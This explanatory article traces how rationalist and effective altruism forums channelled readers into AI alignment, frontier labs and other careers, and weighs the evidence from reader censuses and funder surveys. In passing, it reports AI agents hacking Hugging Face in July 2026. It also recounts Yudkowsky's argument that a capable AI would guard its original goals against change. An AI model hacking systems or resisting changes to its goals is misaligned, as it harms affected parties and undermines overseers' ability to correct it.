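# Career destinations of people recruited through rationalist and AI risk forums

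## How internet forums became a route into work on AI

The rationalist community is a loose movement that formed around a few blogs, chiefly Overcoming Bias and LessWrong in the 2000s and, from 2013, Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members try to reason better using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many came to believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Some readers changed careers because of that belief. They went into alignment research, technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and into frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable general AI models. Others went into trading firms, government or universities, and an unknown number carried on with the jobs they would have had anyway.

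According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew largely from the work of one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and many of the field's most prominent researchers say his essays or fan fiction shaped their decision to join it.

### From a mailing list to the Alignment Forum

Yudkowsky's first online audience gathered on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, risks to human survival and transhumanism, which aims to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", a level on a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how much technological change a person can contemplate calmly. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a short notice, recommends the scale as an aid to persuasion and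 suggests that careful wording can move people up a level.

The list went badly. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky grew exasperated with people who could not reason in ways he thought obvious, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a belief given new evidence), and withdrew to do AI safety research himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, before LessWrong existed, he turned to teaching the habits of thought he believed the research required, hoping to recruit and train other researchers.

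Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In late 2008 the two debated there at length whether a single AI system could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected slower and more widely shared progress. A few months later Yudkowsky moved his essays, known as the Sequences, to a new community site called LessWrong, which opened as a test version on 26 February 2009 and let ordinary users post from early March.

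Yudkowsky's *And Say No More of It* (2009), posted shortly before the site opened, openly states his plan. He had spent years trying to start a movement around AI directly, but it "just wasn't getting traction", so he would "produce rationalists" first and then try to recruit some of them. He insisted that the site had to serve rationality for its own sake, and he asked for a two-month ban on discussing "Friendly AI", his term for AI with goals that are safe for humanity. He wanted a general audience, and he had also noticed that people who thought about building such an AI lost enthusiasm for every humbler task. One commenter, who had been reading for two months, protested that they had come for the AI material.

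The same essay gives an early description of what recruits would do. Yudkowsky puts building the AI last, after the theory. Developing the theory requires theorists, and getting theorists requires steady funding and able mathematicians who have absorbed the outlook. He also retells the old story of the lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen, when an extra hour at the law firm would pay for five people to work in the kitchen. Readers could therefore become theorists or fund them, but the plan did not include jobs at companies selling AI products.

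From February 2010 to March 2015, Yudkowsky also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that directed readers to LessWrong posts. A quarter of respondents to a 2013 survey of the site had found it through the novel. The novel also brought in donors to MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute. When MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it, four named the novel. Enthusiasts later used the book as a deliberate recruiting tool. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in the fan-writing wiki Fanlore, quotes a 2022 text on a scheme to send copies to winners of student olympiads. The winners would read it, pass it to friends, pick up some of its values, and then receive emails introducing them to effective altruism and its career advice.

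Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. It shared members with the rationalist community from the start, and later shared funders too. Some writing appeared on both communities' forums. For example, when Yudkowsky began publishing his book *Inadequate Equilibria* on LessWrong in October 2017, it also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site.

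By then LessWrong had been through a slump. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, after which many core members drifted to other projects, to the growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, or to their own blogs, such as Slate Star Codex, which Scott Alexander started in 2013. *A Brief History of LessWrong* says some people had declared the site dead before a team led by Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017. The rebuilt site gained a companion for technical discussion, the AI Alignment Forum, in 2018. To become members of the forum, people must win "significant trust" from existing members. According to Transformer, a professional job in alignment is not enough to qualify, but good posts on LessWrong can be. LessWrong banned the subject when it opened, but some alignment researchers now publish their findings there first, or only there.

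### Why a reader might change career

Yudkowsky's case for working on AI combined a claim about machines with a claim about where one person's effort counts for most.

The claim about machines starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that nothing in physics limits intelligence to the human level. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, and a mind running a million times faster would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds. He also argued that such a mind would not become decent by itself. Human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so an AI built without great care would probably have goals different from human ones. A capable AI would also protect whatever goals it began with, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make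 him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. Its makers would therefore have to get the goals right first.

Yudkowsky admitted that he could not turn the Gandhi argument into a proof, because the standard mathematics of rational choice broke down when an agent reasoned about rewriting the part of itself that does the reasoning. This gave readers with mathematics degrees a specific unsolved problem to work on, one that hardly anyone was studying. The work that followed became known as agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making.

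His claim about effort was that one more researcher adds little to a crowded and prestigious field. Academic careers steer people towards such fields, he argued, because they reward reliable publication. He thought someone who cared about results should look for a problem with very high stakes and few people working on it. A reader who accepted the whole argument would have to consider what it meant for their own work. Every step is open to challenge. Hanson, for example, disputed the speed of the change, and readers who agreed with him had less reason to hurry.

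### The organisations around the forums

Several institutions developed to take in people persuaded by these arguments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques, mostly at in-person workshops. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a summer camp for talented secondary-school students, began with CFAR's support. 80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

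Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls it the largest funder of AI safety work. In 2016 it made grants to MIRI, CFAR and SPARC. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as Transformer's article on the field's insularity discloses. Its influence now extends well beyond the forums. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the grant-maker helped start and still funds Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026.

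### Where people went

Forum recruits are people whose move towards AI risk can be traced, through their own account or a public record, to these websites or their workshops. Their careers fall into six broad groups.

- Alignment research, at non-profits such as MIRI and Redwood Research or on the safety teams of frontier laboratories.
- Other work at those laboratories, from training models to building products and running the business.
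- Policy and campaigning, which takes in government, policy institutes and public advocacy.
- Finance, including people who are earning to give, that is, taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay.
- Academia, whether or not the research concerns AI.
- Work with no connection to AI risk.

People move between companies, non-profits and government. Paul Christiano was active on LessWrong from 2010 and was doing serious alignment research by 2013. He worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when Transformer described his career. A list of alumni by type of employer would therefore classify him differently depending on the year.

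*What just happened?*, a critical essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how a safety argument drew people to WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a language model browse the web. John Schulman, who was working on the project, argued that a model that can look things up will be more honest. According to the essay, this argument was enough to attract several people who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. WebGPT then became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. ChatGPT inherited much of its code, as the researcher understands it, and a member of the team described the product as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already used a question-and-answer format and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. ChatGPT's launch went on to draw many billions of dollars into AI.

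Judged by motive, a researcher on WebGPT was doing alignment research, but the result looks more like capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more capable. The essay is one insider's reconstruction, and Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has argued that the technique was not very important to ChatGPT, so the example does not settle the larger dispute over such work. It does show why a simple count of "safety" jobs is hard to interpret. Employers and titles are usually public, but motives are self-reported, and informed colleagues can disagree about a project's effect for years after its release.

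### Reading, crediting and what would have happened otherwise

A statement such as "LessWrong produced this researcher" can mean that the person read the site, credits it for their career, or would have done something else without it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

It is easiest to establish that someone read a forum. Christiano's early activity on LessWrong shows that he took part in its discussions, but by itself it isn't evidence of why he chose alignment. Many people read a site because they already share its interests. Wei Dai started a mailing list about the philosophy of possible worlds in 1998, when he was already interested in the technological singularity, the prospect of runaway machine intelligence. In a later message to the list, *everything-list and the Singularity*, he observed that members' interests seemed to correlate strongly with an interest in the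 singularity. He then recommended LessWrong, where he was by then spending most of his online discussion time. Anyone who followed his link and later worked on AI would count as a LessWrong reader, though their interest in AI may well have come first.

A person's own account of what influenced them is better evidence, because they have at least considered the question. People can still misremember, and they tend to recall a vivid book more readily than a supervisor's casual remark or a job advertisement. They may also credit a community out of loyalty, because it includes their friends and employers.

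Whether recruitment did any good depends on what would have happened without the forum, which nobody can observe directly. Without LessWrong, a given mathematician might never have heard of alignment, might have reached the same job three years later through a university group, or might have joined the same company to do different work. The forum made a larger difference in some of these cases than in others, but the mathematician could truthfully name it as a major influence in all three.

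Writers in the field do treat the credit people give a programme as evidence that they would not have entered the field without it. 80,000 Hours doubts that AI safety would have grown nearly as much without active field-building, its term for programmes that bring people into a field. It cites a survey by Coefficient Giving in which over 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in choosing their path. But respondents who name a workshop might have found another route without it. The conclusion may still be right, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the rise of large language models accounts for some of the growth. Comparing people a programme admitted with similar applicants it narrowly rejected would give better evidence of its effect.

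### The missing denominator

Another problem with lists of famous alumni is that nobody knows how many people read the forums. Suppose that 60 well-known AI researchers were once regular readers. If LessWrong had 2,000 regular readers over the period, 3% of them became well-known AI researchers, which would be a very high rate. If it had 200,000, the rate would be 0.03%, and reading LessWrong would typically have led to no visible change of career. These numbers are invented because the real ones are not available. At its peak the site had over 15,000 pageviews a day, which could mean 15,000 people opening one page each or 500 people opening thirty. Daily pageviews also don't account for turnover across the years, or for people who knew only the Harry Potter story.

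The career surveys do not fill the gap, because their organisers chose respondents partly by where they had ended up. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran an invitation-only survey of about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-run future. It expected to have missed many people doing valuable work, because they were too new, because its advisers did not know them well enough, or because the advisers had misjudged them. A more important omission here is people who read the same essays but went into unrelated careers, since the survey was not designed to find them.

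A similar survey followed in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes, describes the respondents to both surveys as people already doing, or relatively likely to do, work on global catastrophic risks. They included staff of AI companies and policy organisations as well as promising newcomers. The surveys were partly intended to evaluate the team's own grants. The post uses them, among other evidence, to argue that past programmes had "large and predictable effects" on people now in AI safety. Surveys of this design can show what successful entrants remember as important, but not how likely a new reader is to follow them, because readers who went elsewhere are not in the sample.

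Any list that starts from public reputation will make research look like a more common destination than it was, because researchers who post under their own names are the easiest recruits to find. A programmer who gives away a third of her salary leaves little public trace, as does a civil servant who drafts rules on AI or an employee of a laboratory that restricts what staff may publish.

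## What readers of LessWrong and effective altruism sites do for a living

Three long-running surveys cover readers in all kinds of jobs, so they describe the ordinary reader better than any list of well-known alumni. Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong users, with gaps, since 2009. Scott Alexander surveys readers of Astral Codex Ten, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism. In the 2014, 2023 and 2024 LessWrong surveys, the most common answer was ordinary programming or IT work, chosen by about a third of respondents each time. The share working in AI rose from 3% to 15% between 2014 and 2024, but that figure is hard to interpret.

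### The surveys and their questions

*2014 Survey Results* reports that 1,503 people took that year's LessWrong census in 27 days. Turnout peaked at 3,083 in 2016 and was down to 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. An organiser of rationalist meetups has run the recent censuses. In 2023 he advertised in several places at different times to see which worked, and 558 people replied over 32 days. About three-quarters had followed a link on LessWrong, and a sixth came from the chat service Discord. He promoted the 2024 census less and got 279 responses.

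*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) invited answers until at least 7 January 2026 and promised an analysis later that month. The analysis does not seem to have appeared, so the 2024 census is still the newest source of figures on occupations.

The census has two questions about work. The first, "What do you currently do?", has options such as for-profit work, government work, study and unemployment. The second is "In what field do you currently work or study?", and respondents choose one field, the most important if they have several. Computing has three options: AI, other academic computer science, and practical work such as programming. A machine learning student, an engineer training models at a frontier laboratory and an alignment researcher would all choose AI, and neither question covers whether their work concerns AI risk.

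Alexander's survey is much larger because every subscriber to his blog gets it by email. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents. The *SSC Survey*, an older form from the blog's previous incarnation, has the same first question about work and a similar one about the respondent's area. Alexander's 2025 write-up gives no breakdown by profession, but about 5,500 people let him publish their answers, so someone could probably produce one. The work-status figures below come from an informal comparison of those published answers with the general population. A language model wrote much of the code for the comparison, so small differences deserve little trust.

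The EA Survey of 2024 had 2,078 respondents. Its career questions are more about people's strategies for doing good than their occupations, so the table has few figures from this survey.

| | LessWrong 2014 | LessWrong 2023 | LessWrong 2024 | Astral Codex Ten 2025 | EA Survey 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,503 | 558 | 279 | 5,975 | 2,078 |
| Mean age | 27.7 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 32.4 |
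| **Work status** | | | | | |
| Students | 37.1%* | 26.1% | 18.9% | 10.6% | 23.3%† |
| For-profit work | 33.0%* | 35.8% | 40.0% | – | – |
| Self-employed | 8.2%* | 8.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 11.7%† |
| Non-profit work | 3.9%* | 6.6% | 9.8% | – | – |
| Government work | 4.0%* | 4.4% | 3.3% | – | – |
| Academics who teach | 5.8%* | 4.2% | 2.9% | – | – |
| **Field of work or study** | | | | | |
| Computing, practical | 33.1%* | 34.8% | 36.7% | – | – |
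| Computing, AI | 2.9%* | 15.6% | 15.4% | – | – |
| Computing, other academic | 7.3%* | 6.1% | 5.6% | – | – |
| Mathematics | 8.4%* | 5.5% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Finance and economics | 4.9%* | 4.2% | 6.4% | – | – |

\* The options for the work question differed slightly in 2014, with an entry for homemakers and no general "other". The original report calculated percentages from all respondents, including those who skipped a question. The percentages here include only those who answered, as in the later censuses.

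† Respondents could give more than one answer, so a student with a full-time job counts in both groups.

### What changed on LessWrong

Taken at face value, the AI row shows that the community moved into the field. About 3% of respondents worked or studied in AI in both 2012 and 2014, and the share was five times as high by 2023.

The share working in AI rose between the 2014 and 2024 censuses because far fewer people in other fields answered. The 2014 census found 42 people in AI, the 2023 census found 82, and the 2024 census found 41. The number who named any other field fell from 1,401 to 444 and then to 226.

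Some readers surely changed field in those years, and the AI industry grew enormously, but the site also changed. Respondents to the 2023 census were asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong became "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years. Their average answer was 6.7 out of 10, and people named the AI content among both the best and the worst things about the site. A site like that will attract people who already work in AI and lose some who came for essays on probability or psychology, which would raise the share of readers in AI even if none of them changed career.

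The other fields changed less. Finance and economics stayed at around 5%, and the apparent rise in 2024 rests on 17 people. The category combines economists and traders, so it gives only an upper limit on the share working in trading firms. Academia is hard to measure because the census has an option only for academics who teach. A doctoral student would probably answer "student", and a university researcher who doesn't teach has no obvious option. The share in non-profit work more than doubled, but the number of people again fell, from 58 in 2014 to 27 in 2024. That category would include people working at a hospital charity as well as those at MIRI.

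The share of census respondents who were students fell from 37% to 19%, while the average age rose by four years. A group of readers may have finished university and kept reading, or the census may now reach fewer newcomers. About half the respondents in 2014 and 2024 had taken an earlier census, compared with under a third in 2023, when the organiser advertised more widely.

Few respondents give much money away. In both 2014 and 2023, the median respondent who answered the donation question had given $100 to charity over the past year. In 2014, at least three-quarters gave nothing to MIRI or CFAR.

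Astral Codex Ten's readers are older, only about a tenth of them are students, and half have a graduate or professional degree. In 2025, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 35% were not very worried or not worried at all, and the rest were neutral. So a large share of readers of one of the community's central blogs do not accept the belief that would give them a reason to change career. The LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten samples cannot simply be added together, because nearly half of the LessWrong respondents in *2022 Survey Results* had also taken Alexander's survey.

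### Changed plans and earning to give

The EA Survey is the only one of the three with a regular question on whether people changed their career plans. Rethink Charity's careers report on the 2019 EA Survey found that 51% of respondents (1,025 people) had done so because of effective altruist principles. According to the engagement report in the *EA Survey 2020* series, almost half of that year's respondents reported changing their plans.

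These figures are high, but they include people who changed their plans without changing jobs. A student who gives up the idea of law school counts, and so does a programmer who decides to work on AI safety, applies everywhere and stays a programmer. The second case seems to be common. In 2019, 296 respondents had worked at an effective altruist organisation, while 607 had never worked at one but had applied or planned to. When people named what kept them from getting more involved, 29% chose a lack of suitable openings and 23% said that jobs at such organisations were too hard to get. Some readers with ordinary jobs therefore tried to enter the field and were turned away. The question about career plans also covers every cause that effective altruists care about, including global poverty and animal welfare, so it does not measure how many people moved towards AI.

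Changes in the survey question account for most of the steep fall in the reported share of people earning to give, which later partly recovered.

- In 2014, 34.1% of the respondents who indicated a career were aiming to earn to give.
- In 2019, 37.8% planned to, but they could choose as many career paths as they liked. Of the 709 people who chose earning to give, 219 also planned to work at an effective altruist organisation.
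- In 2020 the question was about current careers. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found people who were not students spread roughly equally over six groups: earning to give, other for-profit work, effective altruist non-profits, other non-profits, government, and think tanks or advocacy.
- In 2022 respondents had to pick one main strategy for having an impact through their career, and 10.2% chose earning to give.
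- In 2024 the same question gave 15%, second only to research at 18.5%.

Only the last two figures are comparable. They suggest that earning to give became more popular among respondents, but far fewer people took the 2024 survey. About 3,250 people answered the gender question in 2022 and about 1,900 in 2024. If similar numbers answered the careers question, roughly 330 respondents were earning to give in 2022 and 290 in 2024, so the number probably did not rise even though the share did, as with AI on LessWrong.

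In the 2020 data, the median person who reported earning to give donated 4.58% of their income, about $2,000, and only around 30% of the group gave at least 10%. Some were at the start of their careers and may have given more since. Even so, most of them are more like ordinary professionals who give to charity than like the traders with very large donations whom people tend to associate with earning to give.

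### From a percentage to a head count

The LessWrong census has no question on AI risk, but the 2019 EA Survey has a related one. It asked in which areas people had at least three years of work experience or graduate study, and 1,206 answered. Of these, 13 people (1%) had that much experience in technical AI safety, another name for alignment research, compared with 103 (8.5%) in machine learning and 27% in software engineering. Among respondents who were also members of LessWrong, 4% had experience in technical AI safety and 14% in machine learning.

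The survey's figure of 13 experienced alignment researchers in 1,206 can be scaled up to all followers of effective altruism only if researchers were exactly as likely as everyone else to take the survey and answer the question. Under that assumption, if the movement had 10,000 followers in 2019 (an invented number), about 108 of them would have been experienced alignment researchers.

The survey included 13 specialists and 1,193 other people. If specialists were five times as likely as others to answer, the true ratio would be a fifth of the survey's, and there would be about 22 specialists among the 10,000 readers. If they were too busy for surveys and only half as likely to answer, there would be about 213. A larger sample of the same kind would not show which total is closer, because the uncertainty comes from who chose to answer.

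The three-year threshold also means that the figure counts only experienced people in a young field, so it will be lower than the number working in it. Someone who joined a safety team in 2018, for example, would not have counted in 2019.

The calculation is even weaker for LessWrong readers in general, because it would apply the 4% found among the site's members in an effective altruism survey to people who may never have heard of effective altruism. In the 2023 census, 37% of LessWrong respondents did not consider themselves effective altruists.

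### Committed readers answer, and former readers are missing

Daily visitors to a site are more likely than occasional ones to notice its survey, and more willing to take half an hour to complete it. In 2022, 172 of the 186 responses to the LessWrong census came in the first week. In 2023, nearly a quarter of respondents had written a post that reached the site's front page, and 38% had read all or nearly all of the hundreds of essays in Yudkowsky's Sequences. Both shares are almost certainly lower among readers in general.

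Where a survey is advertised also affects who answers it. A critic discussing *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists Results and Analysis* pointed out that LessWrong had promoted the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had not emailed it to its members. The survey therefore probably over-represented LessWrong readers and the careers they tended to choose.

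In the 2024 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities reported career strategies separately for more and less engaged people, which makes it possible to estimate how the mix of the two groups affects the overall results. Among the highly engaged, 22.1% were pursuing research, 9.8% were earning to give, and 3.7% were not focusing their career on impact. Among the less engaged, the figures were 14%, 21.4%, and 17.8%.

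For these numbers to produce the overall 15% earning to give, about 55% of respondents must have been highly engaged. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take part, so the true proportion is probably lower. If it were 20%, the share in research would fall from 18.5% to about 16%, the share earning to give would rise from 15% to about 19%, and the share whose careers had little to do with impact would rise from 10% to 15%. The 20% is a guess, but any figure below 55% would move the shares in the same directions. If less engaged people are under-represented, and those who did answer are typical of those who did not, surveys of this kind overstate how common research is and understate how common ordinary careers are.

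People who have left are a bigger gap, because reweighting cannot correct for their absence. In 2014, 210 respondents to the LessWrong census said they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days. Only 41 gave that answer in 2023, and 20 in 2024, so at least 190 of those early readers either stopped taking the census or described their arrival differently. Early readers are the most useful group for a study of career destinations because they have had the longest careers since first reading Yudkowsky. Some of those missing may now run AI companies and be too busy for surveys. Others may have decided that the argument about AI was wrong and returned to unrelated work, and some may have died. The census data cannot distinguish between these cases.

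A better study would recruit new readers, record what they intended to do, and contact the same people every few years, whether or not they still visited the site. No study of LessWrong readers seems to have done this. The censuses are separate snapshots, and the current organiser no longer has the data from several early ones.

The EA Survey comes closest to tracking the same people over time, because many respondents give an email address or log in to an account. Rethink Priorities has used these details to compare what people planned to donate with what they later gave, though it could follow only a small share of them. It has also matched responses from the 2022 and 2024 surveys to see whether people's politics had shifted. Roughly 77% of the 2022 respondents in that comparison did not reappear in 2024. Presumably some had lost interest in effective altruism, and others had changed their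 email address or ignored the invitation. Rethink Priorities could compare career strategies in the same way for the quarter or so who answered both surveys, but these are the people least likely to have drifted away from effective altruism.

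## What people in AI risk jobs say brought them there

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who had, or seemed likely to get, jobs it considered valuable, and asked what had led them there. This reverses the approach of reader surveys, which start with an audience and record where its members work. When respondents named influences unprompted, effective altruism groups and the careers charity 80,000 Hours came at or near the top in both years. Yudkowsky's writing also did well, and better than LessWrong.

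Both surveys included people working on catastrophic risks other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, and people who run programmes for newcomers. Many of the 2020 respondents were young and had not settled on a field. The published rankings combine all these groups, so they describe people in AI risk jobs only approximately.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its respondents in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran the first survey, asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with promising careers in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. Advisers were supposed to value each person enough to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Rose and Zabel also wanted people whom the advisers had first noticed since mid-2017, because they hoped to learn which programmes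 were working at the time. Of the 242 people they invited, 217 replied. Each respondent received $200, for themselves or a charity, and probably spent about three hours on the form.

This produced an academically elite group of respondents. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. 44% had been undergraduates at one of these universities, compared with roughly 15% in the open EA Survey of 2019. Effective altruism groups at famous universities were therefore unusually likely to have met these respondents. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit respondents gave to groups of any kind. A self-taught programmer who found LessWrong alone was less likely to know one of the advisers.

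### How the 2020 survey assigned credit

In an open question at the start of the form, respondents listed things since their teens that had raised their expected positive impact on the world above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds. They then picked the four that mattered most. Rose sorted the 867 answers by hand. An answer of "80k Coaching", for example, counted as half a point for 80,000 Hours and half a point for the coach.

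Later in the form, respondents rated how much the items on a prepared list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms had helped or hindered them. An item scored 1 point from each respondent it had slightly helped, 3 from each it had helped, and 10 from each it had helped a lot. Each person could answer "helped a lot" only three times. Hindrances scored the same numbers of negative points. Respondents also chose the three items that had helped them most.

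Rose and Zabel calculated every result twice, once counting people equally and once weighting them by the advisers' guess at the value of their careers. In the weighted results, someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as four people with weights of 25. Weighting greatly raised OpenAI's standing among the listed influences, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. "Positive impact" was judged by the respondents and advisers themselves. Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* have since disputed whether recruitment that helped produce companies like OpenAI did good overall.

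The results also depended on how the questions were asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the measures based on a prepared list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of influences unaided. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth named one organisation, work or platform among their top factors, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list. Rose trusted the answers based on the list least, because people asked whether an organisation helped them may instead be answering whether they like it.

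### What the 2020 respondents credited

Rose combines the measures in *Introduction & Takeaways* and identifies a leading group of influences that scored well however the survey asked about them. It includes the works of Yudkowsky and of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. The others are 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the movement's conferences), and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

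LessWrong and CFAR are in a second group, which did as well as the first on some measures and worse on others. Respondents had to treat LessWrong as separate from Yudkowsky's writing, even though much of that writing first reached its readers through the site. MIRI and SPARC are in neither group. When respondents credited a programme that MIRI and CFAR ran together, Rose split the credit equally, so the gap between those two organisations depends partly on that choice. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure because it feared that readers would judge low-scoring organisations too harshly on weak evidence.

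Respondents gave organisations 60% to 70% of the credit they assigned to items on the prepared list, and gave written work of all kinds 20% to 30%. Most influences on a career were not on the list. Half or slightly more of the answers to the open question had no clear connection to effective altruism or rationalist ideas. For example, people named their mothers or their own altruism.

Respondents also reacted negatively to items connected with the rationalist community more often than to other items, although some of these items had a large positive effect overall. Rose points out that the survey could not reach anyone these influences had driven away completely. If rationalist writing puts off more newcomers than a university group does, the survey makes its influence look better than it is.

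### The 2023 answers

The second survey had 329 respondents. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, published some of its results in 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Her figures come from one open question, in which respondents named the four influences that mattered most to their current career path. The table shows these figures alongside the 2020 groupings.

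| Influence | Place in 2020 | Respondents naming it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | Leading group, with other local groups | 82 (25%) |
| 80,000 Hours | Leading group | 66 (20%) |
| Effective altruism conferences | Leading group, as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 38 (12%) |
| Yudkowsky's writing | Leading group | 37 (11%) |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | Second group (LessWrong only) | 15 (5%), of whom 12 (4%) named LessWrong |
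| Singer's writing | Leading group | 14 (4%) |
| Bostrom's writing | Leading group | 12 (4%) |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Leading group | 9 (3%) |
| Scott Alexander's writing | Neither group | 9 (3%) |
| ESPR, a European rationality camp for teenagers | Neither group | 7 (2%) |
| CFAR | Second group | Not in the published list |
| MIRI | Neither group | Not in the published list |

Adding up the percentages for the forums could count some people more than once, because respondents could name several. Yudkowsky's writing, Lightcone, Alexander's writing and ESPR received 68 mentions in total. Those mentions came from 21% of respondents if nobody named more than one of the four, or 11% if everyone who named Lightcone, Alexander's writing or ESPR also named Yudkowsky's writing. Both figures are below the 25% for university groups.

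Bergal also reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours cites this result in its case for field-building, though it is one of the team's grantees and came second in the survey.

### Whether forums lost ground

The difference between the 2020 and 2023 results is not good evidence that the forums declined, because the 2020 groupings combine prompted and unprompted measures, while the 2023 table is entirely unprompted. Yudkowsky's works were among the leading influences in the 2020 groupings, and in 2023 more than twice as many people named a university group. But on the unprompted measures in 2020, with the career weights applied, local and university groups were already ahead of the forums, ranking first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours.

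The share of respondents who named Yudkowsky's writing may have risen. In 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism came third in the unweighted count of top factors, named by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents. If 80,000 Hours and local groups were the top two, at most about 7% named Yudkowsky's writing that year, compared with 11% in 2023. This is a guess, because the weighted and unweighted rankings differed and different people sorted the answers each time.

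A real decline is more likely for CFAR, which ranked fourth in that 2020 count but is missing from a 2023 list that includes influences with only five mentions. Bostrom's writing and his institute also had few mentions in 2023, so any decline wasn't limited to the rationalist community.

The surveys also cover different periods. Rose thinks most of the effects recorded in 2020 happened between 2015 and 2018, and Bergal dates those in the second survey mainly to 2020–2022. Neither survey provides much information about people who became interested after ChatGPT came out. Bergal believes newcomers are now more likely to discover AI safety without going through effective altruism first, which could since have made effective altruism groups less important too.

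### Ryan Kidd's path

The forums may instead influence people early, before groups and workshops provide the later, more memorable steps. Bergal's post includes career stories from nine people, most of them condensed by the language model Claude. The story from Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, illustrates this pattern.

Kidd read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and LessWrong at secondary school, but he did not expect human-level AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. By then he was doing a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland, where he helped run the effective altruism group. His concern moved from climate change to nuclear winter, and then to AI after he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. He took an online course in AI safety, failed to get posts at two research institutes, and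 joined the pilot of MATS. He also went to Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk in Berkeley, where he met several future colleagues. After he sent one of the MATS organisers a document on how to improve the programme, they invited him to join them.

Kidd ranked the influences on him himself:

1. the university group
2. *The Precipice*
3. Icecone
4. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which led him to LessWrong
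5. a MATS reading group
6. his unsuccessful application to one of the research institutes
7. the research phase of MATS

If a survey asked for four influences, as in 2023, this list would add one mention to Yudkowsky's writing and none to LessWrong. If it asked for only three, his answer would no longer show any link to the forums. MATS, the programme he now runs, would not be counted in either case.

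Kidd's early reading may not have been necessary. He knew Yudkowsky's arguments for years without acting on them, and someone who had never read the novel could have joined the same group and picked up the same book. But the novel may have made him receptive to a group that other physics students ignored. Kidd says he learned "heroic responsibility" from it, the idea that a person should answer for outcomes and not only for doing their assigned part.

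Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a similar delay. He read the same novel at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At 17 or 18 he attended ESPR. As a student at Cambridge he still expected to go into finance, and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". 80,000 Hours persuaded him on a call that he could explore the option without first being certain, and put him in touch with people doing the work. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships and then joined Anthropic.

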